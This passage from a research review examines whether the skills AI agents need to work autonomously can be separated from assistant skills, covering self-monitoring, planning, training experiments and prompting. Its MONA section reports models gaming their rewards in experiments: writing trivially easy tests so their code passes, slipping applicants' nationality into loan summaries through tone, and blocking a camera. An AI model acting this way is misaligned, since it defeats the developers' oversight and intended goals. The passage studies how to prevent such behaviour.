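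The block tasks have the same ambiguity. A model that stops measuring too soon may wrongly judge that its estimate is good enough, in which case it lacks self-monitoring rather than persistence. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark that it should take more measurements rules out this explanation for one run, but not for the others.

### Two kinds of self-knowledge

A model can be good at judging its own work in one way and poor in another. Suppose it attempts ten software repairs and gets six right. If it gives each repair a 60 percent chance of being right, it is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches its success rate, but a developer can't tell from these figures which repairs to check. If it gives the six good repairs 95 percent and the four bad ones 90 percent, it is badly overconfident, yet its *discrimination* is perfect, because every success has a higher figure than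 every failure. A developer who notices the pattern can find all the bad repairs by checking those marked 90 percent.

Researchers usually score discrimination as the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence. Perfect discrimination scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. An agent working alone needs discrimination to decide which results to check again, and calibration to decide whether a risky step is worth taking.

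### Predicting success before and during a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models, before they wrote any code, to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the two kinds of task apart. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

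Ten models worked on SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and estimated their chance of success after each call. Most models' estimates did not improve as they got to know the task, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their discrimination improved at first, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve. But their confidence also rose slowly on the other tasks, and in the later steps their discrimination fell below its starting level. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after finishing than after the first call. GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, was the only model that became much less overconfident.

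Barkan and colleagues had also expected reasoning models to do better, because reasoning training might encourage a model to correct its course, but these models did no better than the others and sometimes did worse. In the running-sum experiments, by contrast, reasoning let models keep adding correctly despite earlier errors. It seems a model can gain that ability without getting better at judging whether a long job is going well.

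Another experiment tested what the models did with their estimates. Each model was offered nine programming tasks, one after another, and could accept or decline each. It earned a dollar if its code worked and lost a dollar if it didn't. It could do half of the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. After a few offers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half and making a profit, whereas GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

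Sonnet had become more selective without getting better at telling which tasks it could do. Being selective raises earnings as long as a model already ranks tasks better than chance. For example, a model that accepts ten offers and succeeds at five wins five dollars and loses five, but if it takes only the five it is surest of and gets four right, it makes three dollars. The models' decisions were also largely consistent with their stated chances of success, so they lost money because those estimates were too high, not because they reasoned badly about risk. An agent can therefore act more cautiously after a few failures without gaining new self-knowledge.

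In the short-task and job-offer experiments, the researchers turned reasoning off so that models could not solve a problem before predicting the result. Those results may underestimate what a reasoning model can do in normal use. The study of longer tasks did not have this limitation, but its newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Reliability and general ability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. The models did 165 research tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each, and rated their confidence when they finished. The paper's idea of reliability comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable agent behaves consistently, copes with small changes, can tell when it is likely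 to fail, and does little harm when it fails.

Their score for consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Suppose two models both succeed 60 percent of the time. One always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and never the other 40, so *p* is always 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. The other solves every task in three attempts out of five, so its consistency is (0.2)², or 0.04. Someone could safely leave the first model alone with the 60 tasks it can do, but the second might fail at anything. Consistency was low for all the models, and the larger ones were often less consistent than the smaller ones.

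Most models coped well with simulated tool failures, but some did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions. The most recent models broke fewer of the customer-service rules. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Calibration tended to improve with general capability. It was better in larger models and noticeably better in recent ones, especially the Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. A more capable model is therefore more likely to estimate its success rate accurately, but it can't necessarily identify which of its answers are wrong.

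Even the improvement in calibration may not reflect much new skill. If a model always reports 95 percent confidence and its success rate rises from 50 to 90 percent, the gap between confidence and success shrinks from 45 points to 5, even though the model is no better at judging its own answers. Rabanser and colleagues accept that, in the extreme case, a model that is always right can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting certainty. They also found that calibration looked much better after they removed 24 faulty tasks from τ-bench, because the original benchmark had penalised models for being confident in correct answers. Discrimination depends less directly on the success rate, so its uneven progress is better evidence that self-monitoring is partly separate from general ability.

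Weak discrimination looks promising for people who want good assistants that work poorly alone. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest. It may be a useful assistant if someone checks its work, but it would be unacceptable working alone. Barkan and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that cannot foresee its own failures is a less dangerous cyberattacker, because a single failed step can expose an attack.

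The drawback is that a supervisor has to do extra checking, although she may hardly notice it if she would have checked everything anyway.

### Explaining a failure

Self-monitoring also includes working out what went wrong, which *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests separately from noticing that something did. The paper uses 1,821 records of agents playing text games, doing simulated chores, shopping and planning trips. The agents' failures include walking back and forth between the same two places and ignoring an explicit warning. Two models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, had to say whether each record contained a failure, then where it was, then what had caused it.

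Both models correctly said whether there was a failure in about 94 or 95 percent of cases, but got all three answers right in fewer than 30 percent. They had the most trouble explaining the cause. The high score for noticing failures isn't very informative, because Huang and colleagues had selected records that contained failures, so a model that always answered "yes" would probably have done about as well.

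GPT-4.1 explained failures better than Qwen3-32B. When the location of the failure was known, a third model acting as judge gave GPT-4.1's explanations an average of 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.60 for Qwen3-32B's. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference is unsurprising because explaining why an agent failed is much like debugging. That similarity also makes diagnosis less likely than discrimination to be a skill specific to autonomy. The models were also judging other agents' records, and they may be worse at finding faults in their own work.

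### Choices that look good at first

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that reasoning one step at a time is different from planning, and that better reasoning will not close the gap. Their main test uses questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts. For example, to find the official language of the country where the director of the film *Amadeus* was born, the agent should go from the film to its director, then to his birthplace, the country and finally the language. The film also has a link to its own language, which looks relevant because the question asks about a language, but it leads to the wrong answer, English.

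Wang and colleagues call such links "myopic traps". Every network in the test contained a route to the answer, and the researchers kept the model the same while they changed how it chose links:

- With *single-step* choice, the agent takes whichever link looks best at the moment.
- With *beam search*, it keeps several promising routes open but still ranks them by how good each step looked.
- With *lookahead*, it first simulates where each link would lead.
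- FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates many possible routes, scores each as a whole, and uses the scores to revise its opinion of the first link.

| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Correct answers on CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
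| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

CWQ is one of the study's three question sets, and the last column averages results across four models and two kinds of agent. Keeping several routes open did not help agents avoid traps, because the misleading link still looked good and stayed among the top choices.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the runs by where the first error occurred. Single-step and beam-search agents that made a mistake in the first few steps rarely recovered. Agents with lookahead recovered more often, wherever the first error occurred. Planning therefore made early mistakes less common and the remaining ones easier to correct.

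In the most revealing experiment, the researchers controlled only the first link each agent followed. All the methods did about equally well when that link was correct, and all of them failed when it led into a trap. A person who chose the first link for a single-step agent would therefore have made up for its lack of planning, which is close to what the working test requires of an autonomy-specific skill. But these routes are only a few links long, so the first link is a large part of the task. Someone supervising a week-long project would have to correct many more choices.

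### How FLARE plans

FLARE spreads its simulations over the available links by repeatedly exploring the link with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × √(ln *N* / (*n* + 1)).

*Q* is the average score of the routes FLARE has simulated through that link, *n* is how many times it has tried the link, *N* is the total number of simulations from the current position, and *c* sets how much it favours links it has rarely tried. Suppose *c* is 1, and FLARE has tried one link eight times with an average score of 0.6 and another once with a score of 0.5. The formula gives about 1.09 for the first and 1.55 for the second, so FLARE explores the second next. Without the extra weight for rarely tried links, it could settle on a link that merely did well in the first simulations.

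By default, each simulation runs three steps ahead. The agent then takes only the best first step and plans again from its new position, so it does not have to follow the rest of a flawed plan.

### Whether stronger models still need help

Wang and colleagues support their argument with a proof. If an agent chooses each step by a score, and link A scores higher than link B, one can always construct a network in which A leads to nothing and B leads to an enormous reward. Beam search fails in the same way if there are enough high-scoring dead ends to displace the right route. Looking even one step further ahead solves some problems that no step-by-step scoring can.

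The proof is correct, but it applies only to agents that score each step without considering what comes later. A language model can consider consequences when it judges a step. For example, it can write that the film's language is not the language the question asks about, and discard the link. Whether to call this "reasoning" or "planning" is partly a choice of words, but in the experiments the models often failed to do it.

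Within the range tested, FLARE was no less useful to models with greater general ability. On CWQ, with one kind of agent, it raised Llama 8B from 46.9 to 58.1 percent and GPT-4o from 58.2 to 73.6. With the other kind, the gains were 8 and 10 points. Llama 8B with FLARE thus did about as well as or better than GPT-4o choosing one step at a time. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of the models in this comparison were reasoning models.

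A test on simulated household chores suggests that the gap may be smaller in newer models. An agent choosing one step at a time completed 61.3 percent of the chores, and FLARE raised this to 77.8 percent. An agent that was trained with reinforcement learning and thought before acting completed 77.4 percent without FLARE. Wang and colleagues call this partial lookahead and argue that such an agent cannot properly revise its early choices. But the trained agent scored only 0.4 percentage points below the agent using FLARE, so training seems to have provided nearly all the benefit of explicit planning on these tasks.

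Extra lookahead helped the reasoning model o4-mini at Checkers Jumping. But the harness hid the model's earlier moves, so the gain is little evidence of how well it plans when it can see its whole history.

Arghal and colleagues studied planning in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, by using probes to try to read its next ten moves from its internal activity. They predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 percent of the time afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, however, prediction worked better before reasoning than after. They predicted five moves in a row correctly 7.3 percent of the time before the model reasoned, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing.

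The later measurement came just before the model had to name a single move, when it needed only the next move. Any longer plan could still be in its written chain of thought, where the model can look it up, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes the model more short-sighted.

FLARE also shows how difficult it would be to hold planning back on its own. The same kind of model proposes the links and compares the simulated routes, so the model could already recognise a better route, and single-step agents failed because nothing made them use that ability. A developer could avoid training the habit of using it, but could remove the ability only by making the model worse at comparing courses of action, which an assistant also needs to do.

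## Training studies on whether one group of skills brings the other

Unlike correlations between benchmark scores, a training experiment can show whether one skill depends on another. Researchers start with identical copies of one model and vary only the training. If the copies then differ more than copies trained the same way would, the change in training caused the difference.

### The ideal comparison

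To find out whether the two groups of skills can develop separately, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing. One copy would practise long software jobs alone and be scored only on the finished work. The other would practise the same jobs cut into short pieces, each starting from files that an expert had left in good order, so it would never have to deal with its own earlier mistakes. The researchers would then test both copies on reasoning and coding questions, on long jobs done alone, and on long jobs done with a developer who has a fixed amount of time to help.

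If the second copy does as well as the first on the questions and with the developer but finishes far fewer jobs alone, AI developers could leave long jobs out of training with little loss to the model's usefulness as an assistant. If it finishes just as many alone, it learned the skills for working alone from the short pieces, and leaving out long jobs would not hold those skills back. If it does worse on the questions, training on long jobs also improved the first copy's reasoning or coding.

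The tests would have to be large. On 500 questions, two equally good models that each score about 70 percent will often differ by 3 percentage points by chance. Results also vary between training runs, so the researchers would need several pairs of copies. Published experiments have used parts of this design, mostly with small models.

### Four habits in two small models

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied why the same reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. They trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. Both models were poor at the game at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30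 percent.

Qwen's answers showed four habits that were rare in Llama's. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, they might look like this:

- *Backward chaining*: the model starts from the target and works out that 32 is 8 × 4, so it needs an 8.
- *Subgoal setting*: it sets out to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3.
- *Backtracking*: it tries 30 − (25 + 3), gets 2, abandons that approach and tries 30 − 25 + 3.
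- *Verification*: it checks that this makes 8, and that 8 × 4 makes 32.

Backtracking resembles error recovery, verification resembles self-monitoring, and the other two are planning on a small scale.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, and briefly trained Llama to imitate them. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama did at least as well as Qwen. Solutions that reached the wrong answer worked as well as correct ones, so the improvement came from the way of searching. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while the two planning habits faded.

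Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that imitation barely taught models to correct themselves. The results may differ because reinforcement learning followed Llama's imitation training and rewarded the model for correcting its own mistakes.

### Reasoning without the habits

If a model also needs these habits to work alone, a developer might want to keep them out. Two control experiments suggest that this would limit or harm its reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on examples whose chain of thought was either empty or filled with meaningless placeholders. It then reached only 30 to 35 percent, about the same as without the examples. Training on empty chains also harmed Qwen, which stopped trying out the habits it had started with.

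In the other control, which is closer to the ideal comparison, the researchers further trained two copies of Llama on mathematical text, using 8.3 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) for each copy and the same format for both. One set of texts contained many examples of the four habits, and the other contained very few. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the copy trained on the first set did about as well as Qwen, while the other improved much less.

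A model that never acquires the habits therefore seems to gain much less from training in reasoning, at least on Countdown. The game probably exaggerates the loss, because solving a puzzle means trying combinations and discarding most of them, whereas many questions people ask an assistant require little search. The controls also kept the habits out before the model had learned to reason, so they don't show what would happen if a developer removed the habits from a finished reasoning model.

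It could be difficult to confirm that these skills had been removed from such a model. Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing that a result was too high and just tried one combination after another until it found the right one. A developer who penalised written self-checking might likewise get a model that still checks its work but no longer writes that it is doing so.

Verification and backtracking, the two habits that reinforcement learning strengthened, can also occur separately. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) sorts the steps in a model's reasoning by the same four habits. It counts a step as verification if it only checks a result, and as backtracking if it abandons a failed approach, which is close to the distinction between noticing an error and repairing it. But every set of habit examples in the Countdown experiments included backtracking, so those experiments don't show how well a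 model would reason if it had learned to check its work but not to abandon a failed approach.

These findings concern what reasoning needs. Gandhi and colleagues did not test whether Llama also became better at working alone, so their results don't show whether a model that learns to recover from mistakes in its chain of thought also gets better at recovering from mistakes it makes when acting in the world.

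### Software repair and mathematics

Other experiments test the reverse, whether training on practical work improves general reasoning. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to repair software, using records of changes that programmers had made to public projects. For each problem, the model received a description of a fault and the full text of the relevant files, reasoned about them, and wrote a repair. A repair in the wrong format scored −1, and any other repair scored between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its text matched the programmer's.

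Wei and colleagues trained a second copy of the model to imitate worked solutions to similar faults, mixed with examples of general coding and conversation. They then tested both copies and the original on tasks other than software repair.

| Test (scores in percent) | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing single functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using code libraries (mean of two tests) | 28.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 |
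| Working out what code does (mean of two tests) | 61.2 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
| Mathematics, strict marking | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient marking | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Reinforcement learning on software repair raised most of these scores and lowered none. The mathematics score rose 10.5 points under strict marking but only 2.8 under lenient marking, because strict marking accepts an answer only in a set format, which the original model often failed to use.

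The result for imitation also depends on how mathematics is marked. Wei and colleagues conclude that imitation made the model worse on average. If the five kinds of test count equally, the model's average fell from 63.2 to 61.8 with strict marking in mathematics but rose from 64.7 to 65.4 with lenient marking. The imitation copy was worse at writing functions and using libraries, but the evidence that it lost mathematical ability is weak.

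Format also affected the repair results. With one attempt per fault, the original model produced a correctly formatted repair for 12 percent of faults and fixed 5 percent. With 20 attempts, the figures rose to 45 and 17 percent. After reinforcement learning, the model produced a correctly formatted repair for 96 percent of faults in one attempt and fixed 35 percent. Both the original model with 20 attempts and the trained model with one fixed a little over a third of the faults for which they produced a correctly formatted repair. The original model may have formatted repairs correctly mostly for easier faults, so training probably did teach it something about repair, but less than the rise from 5 to 35 percent suggests.

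The model in *SWE-RL* never practised working alone. It wrote each repair in a single response, with the right files in front of it, and did not see whether the repair worked. This is close to what an assistant does when a developer pastes in code. *SWE-RL* is therefore evidence that practising one shared ability can improve others, but it does not show whether practising long autonomous jobs would do the same.

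The training carried over somewhat to other parts of the job. To repair real faults on SWE-bench Verified, the model followed a fixed sequence of steps that included finding the right files and writing tests that reproduced the fault. It had not trained on either task, yet it did both well enough for the whole system to fix 41 percent of the faults. But the software controlled the order of the steps, collected 500 candidate repairs for each fault, and used up to 30 of the model's tests to help choose one, so the model itself needed very little persistence.

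### Chains of school problems

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) compare training on short and long problems more directly in *h1*. They made long problems by joining short ones from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, using the answer to each as a number in the next. In one chain, a babysitter earns 10 dollars, a wallet costs ten times that, its buyer is 5 dollars short, and a man writes letters of 5 pages each. The model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. It is scored only on the final answer, 1,040, and a mistake at any step will usually make that answer wrong.

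The researchers trained copies of Qwen-2.5-3B on single problems or on chains of problems, using the same amount of computing for each. The chains started at one problem and grew to five in stages. The table shows how often each copy solved new chains.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
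| Single problems | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Chains of up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

The two trained copies were about equally good at single problems, but the one that had practised chains was much better at chains, so training on short problems had not also taught the longer skill.

By the simple task-length formula, a model that solves 82.8 percent of single problems should solve 0.828², or about 69 percent, of chains of two. The original solved only 35 percent. Motwani and colleagues explain the shortfall by adding a second kind of reliability to the formula:

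*s*ⱼ = *p* × *σ*ⱼ × *s*ⱼ₋₁.

Here *s*ⱼ is the chance that the first *j* answers are all correct, *p* is the accuracy on single problems, and *σ*ⱼ is the reliability of whatever else the *j*th problem in a chain requires, such as keeping track of earlier answers. From the table, *σ*₂ is about 0.51 for the original model, 0.49 after training on single problems and 0.79 after training on chains. Training on single problems therefore raised *p* a little and left *σ*₂ almost unchanged, while training on chains raised both.

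Part of *σ* may reflect unfamiliar numbers rather than length. Feeding one answer into the next problem produces odd quantities, such as an implausibly expensive wallet, and the model may be worse at handling them. Practice on chains would help with this as well.

To test whether training on the chains had taught the model a new ability or only made it use an existing one more readily, the researchers gave the original and trained models up to 128 attempts at chains of six, seven and eight problems, longer than any in the training. If the original model already had the ability, it should have caught up as it got more attempts, but it stayed well behind. However, 128 attempts can miss a rare ability. A model that solves a chain once in a thousand attempts has only about a 12 percent chance of solving it within 128.

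### The effect on harder reasoning

So far, these results favour the view that the two groups of skills can be separated, because the copy trained on single problems lost nothing on them. On harder tests, though, it usually did worse than the copy trained on chains.

| Test (scores in percent) | Original | Single problems | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 64.2 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
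| School problems with added conditions (GSM-Symbolic P2) | 43.1 | 47.6 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest | 5.1 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Propositional logic | 22.9 | 12.4 | 47.1 |
| Following links through a long list (Hash-hop) | 16.0 | 14.8 | 18.7 |

Some of these differences are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 3.6-point advantage is about one more problem solved, and the 3 points on MATH-500 could be due to chance. The gap in propositional logic is much too large to be due to chance, although it is partly the result of training on single problems, which made the model worse than the original. Training on chains slightly lowered scores in geometry and in a simulation called the game of life.

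The amount of training may also explain some of the difference. The five stages of chain training took 1,000 steps in total, but the single-problem copy in these harder tests may be the one from the end of the first stage, after only 200 steps.

A likely reason for the advantage is that hard reasoning problems are long chains of steps, even if nobody has divided them into parts. If so, a developer who left out practice on long problems could expect to lose little on easy questions and more on difficult ones. Assistants and unsupervised AI would still share the ability to reason, but its most valuable part would be tied to the skill of keeping a long piece of work on track.

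These chains are quite different from a job that takes a day. The model solved each chain in one response, without tools, and nothing changed while it worked. A copy that is good at chains might still be poor at recovering from a failed command.

With this method, the difficulty of long tasks may not be enough to keep a model from learning them. Long tasks are hard to learn from directly because a model that almost never succeeds almost never gets a reward. The original Qwen solved about one in 28 five-problem chains, and training on those chains alone did little for it. Motwani and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the number of attempts needed for each useful update grows exponentially with task length if training starts at full length, but only in proportion to length if the tasks get longer in stages. The researchers built the stages entirely from existing short problems,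 so a lack of long tasks to train on may not be much of an obstacle.

### Training without resets

When developers train agents, they usually restore the environment to a clean state after every task, so the agent never has to deal with the files, notes and mistakes it left behind in earlier tasks. Ordinary agent training therefore already leaves out some of the practice a system needs to work alone for days.

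In *No Reset*, Romain Froger and colleagues tested the effect of this omission. Voss (2026) reports in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* that the researchers turned two benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which nothing is reset. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), GAIA2 consists of tasks in simulated email, calendar, shopping and other everyday applications, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of complex coding tasks. Agents that did well on single tasks became less reliable as the sessions went on. The researchers then trained agents on whole sequences, so that training included the effects of early actions on later tasks. These agents were more reliable over a session, and the improvement carried over to kinds of task they had not trained on.

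Voss gives no scores, so the size of these effects is unclear. Voss also does not report whether training on sequences changed how well the agents reasoned or did single tasks, which is the result that matters most here.

*CRONOS* (2026) trained two models that control robot arms, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, either with ordinary resets or with continuous practice, and then had them do four tasks in a row. Success on the first task was about the same after both kinds of training. On the second task, OpenVLA succeeded 40 percent of the time after continuous practice and 26 percent after training with resets, while SpatialVLA succeeded 33 percent of the time after continuous practice and 18 percent after training with resets. On the fourth task, continuous practice nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and tripled SpatialVLA's.

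If the same holds for software agents, developers could keep resetting the environment during training and get a system that does single tasks well but gets worse over a long session. A person who tidied up between tasks would offset most of this weakness. This is only a reasonable guess, though, because robot arms differ from language models that write software.

The robotics paper *Leave no Trace* (2017) suggests why resets make a difference. It had simulated robots learn tasks such as swinging a ball on a string into a cup. Without resets, a robot that practised only the task never learned to catch the ball when it started below the cup. Training a second controller to return everything to the starting position after each attempt solved this, because the robot kept getting fresh practice. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes this second controller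 as a policy for autonomous recovery. Resets from outside served the same purpose, so the robot needed to recover by itself only if nobody else put things back.

Resetting is easy for software but not for everything. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* points out that a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a coding project, but can't have a thousand agents practise buying things on a live shopping site. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that a complete reset of a phone takes several minutes, and notes that a post on social media can't be undone from the phone. Its training system therefore returns to the home screen after each task and leaves most other changes in place, with only an occasional full reset. The developers welcome the leftover changes as practice for real use. Where resets are slow or difficult, agents may get practice in working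 among the results of their earlier actions because it is easier to train them that way.

Keeping earlier work can also help an agent. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) ran five agents on series of research tasks, with and without what they had saved from earlier tasks. All five reached good solutions sooner on average when they had the saved work, although the benefit varied widely between agents and kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained enough to nearly catch up with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were the best when every task started fresh. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) may reconcile this with the losses that Voss describes. In long data-analysis sessions, a reset midway helped agents whose work was going badly and hurt those whose work was going well. The agents also took fewer steps per request as the sessions went on, which may have made them less likely to catch an early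 mistake. An agent therefore benefits from keeping its earlier work mainly if it has made few errors or can find them.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Leaving out long tasks is a passive form of restraint, and the skills might develop anyway. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a more active one, aimed at *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers would not want. A model can prepare a hack over several steps without any single step revealing it.

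Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with all the rewards that follow. At step *i* of a task with *T* steps, the model learns to choose the action that maximises

*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T,

often with less weight on later rewards. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", it learns to maximise only

*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate, made before the results are known, of how useful the action will be later on. The model can still learn to do things that pay off in the long run, but only if the overseer can see in advance that they will.

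In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. To use invented numbers, suppose thorough tests earn 0.9 and lead to code that earns 0.6, while very simple tests also earn 0.9 but lead to code that earns 0.95. Ordinary training favours the simple tests because their total reward is 1.85 rather than 1.5. MONA counts only the 0.9 when the model writes the tests, so it doesn't favour either kind. The results roughly matched this example. The model with ordinary training learned to write simple tests and earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

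In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then used the summaries to decide on the applications. The data were constructed so that knowing the nationality allowed a perfect score. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully. With MONA it did not, and its score was close to the best possible without knowing the nationality.

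### What the restraint costs

In these two experiments, the reward lost under MONA was reward the developers did not want the model to earn. A third experiment shows that MONA can also make an agent fail at the intended task. A simulated agent was meant to push one block into a hole but could earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps of reward the training optimized over and how accurate the overseer's estimates were. With accurate estimates, an agent trained on one step at a time did the task properly. With worse estimates, the agent needed training over more steps to succeed at all, but with too many steps it learned to block the camera. Even with quite poor estimates, there was a range in between where the agent did the task without cheating.

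The researchers expect MONA to reduce performance more in systems that could otherwise surpass people. AlphaGo's Move 37 looked like a mistake to expert players at the time, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think better monitoring is enough.

None of these results shows how MONA affects reasoning or coding in general. In the programming experiment, the model already solved such problems well, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

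There is some reason to expect reasoning to survive. A step ends only when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a long chain of thought can fit inside a single step. A developer could keep rewarding correct answers to hard questions and apply the restraint only to sequences of actions. People who want capable but dependent assistants are looking for something close to this separation. But if Gandhi and colleagues are right about what makes a good reasoner, the model would still learn to backtrack and check its work inside each chain of thought, and might then do the same between steps.

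MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from working alone. An agent trained this way can still follow a long plan if each step looks sensible to the overseer, and it could learn to recover from errors in ways the overseer would approve of. But it can't learn from the reward to recover in ways that work for reasons nobody foresaw.

Keeping the restraint means giving up a convenient source of training data. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a summary, with a fixed copy of the model making the loan decisions, the hints about nationality came back. Approval for an early step therefore can't depend on how the job turned out. In software, this rules out judging a first edit by whether the finished program passes its tests, which is one of the cheapest ways to train an agent on long jobs.

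### The missing comparison at the frontier

None of these experiments compares a frontier model trained on long autonomous jobs with a copy trained without them. The largest language model of known size in them is the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in *SWE-RL*, and neither of its trained copies practised working alone. The clearest comparisons of short and long practice used a 3-billion-parameter model and robot arms. Larger models might transfer more from one kind of task to another, which would make the skills harder to separate.

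Developers also have little commercial reason to train the second copy. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* says the laboratories are mainly betting that training on millions of tasks with checkable results, in thousands of different environments, will produce general problem-solving skills. It says these skills include making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. A copy trained without the long tasks would probably lack one of the main skills the laboratories are trying to produce.

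## How easily missing skills can be added afterwards

If a developer left long autonomous jobs out of training and released a model that reasons and codes well but works poorly alone, the model might not stay that way for long. People who build products on a model can change its instructions, the harness around it and sometimes the model itself. The easier it is to add the missing skills through such changes, the less protection a developer gets from leaving them out.

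### A few sentences of instructions

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommends three reminders for any agent built on GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from 2025. The first is to keep going until the user's request is completely resolved, and the second is to read files with tools instead of guessing what they contain. The third, which is optional, is to plan before each tool call and reflect on the results. OpenAI reports that the three together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%".

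OpenAI doesn't specify whether the gain was 20 percentage points or a fifth of the earlier score. Its best set-up for the model solved 55 percent of the problems. If that was the score with the reminders, the score without them was either 35 percent or about 46 percent. The smaller gain seems more likely, because OpenAI marked gains in percentage points with "abs" when it announced the model, but not in the guide. Even nine points is a lot for three short paragraphs. Explicit planning alone raised the score by only 4 percent, so the other two reminders probably account for most of the gain, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for persistence.

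Instructions don't change a model's weights, so GPT-4.1 must already have been able to solve the extra problems, and OpenAI describes it as being in a "chatbot-like state" without the reminders. This is good evidence that what looks like a missing ability to persist is partly a matter of disposition. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 on many examples of agents solving problems, so the reminders may have brought out habits from that training. They might help much less with a model that had never practised working alone. In the block-building experiments, encouragement made up for only part of the shortfall.

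Instructions can also reduce persistence. GPT-5 is thorough by default, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* suggests giving it a limited number of tool calls or telling it when to check in with the user. To increase persistence, the same page offers a sample instruction that tells the model not to ask a person to confirm its assumptions. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI still advises developers of coding agents to specify when the model should continue and when it should ask for help. If a developer held back only persistence, customers could restore it with a paragraph of instructions.

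In the invoicing example, a reminder would get the model to try a third repair after the second one failed, but it wouldn't make the third idea any better. A reminder also can't do much for a model that can't repair its errors. In the recovery experiments, most models did no better after being told exactly where they had gone wrong.

### Changing how errors reach the model

When a tool fails, the harness usually adds the error message to the transcript as the tool's output. The model then has to decide whether to repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user. Repeating the call makes sense if a server was briefly unavailable, but not if the model lacks permission to read the data.

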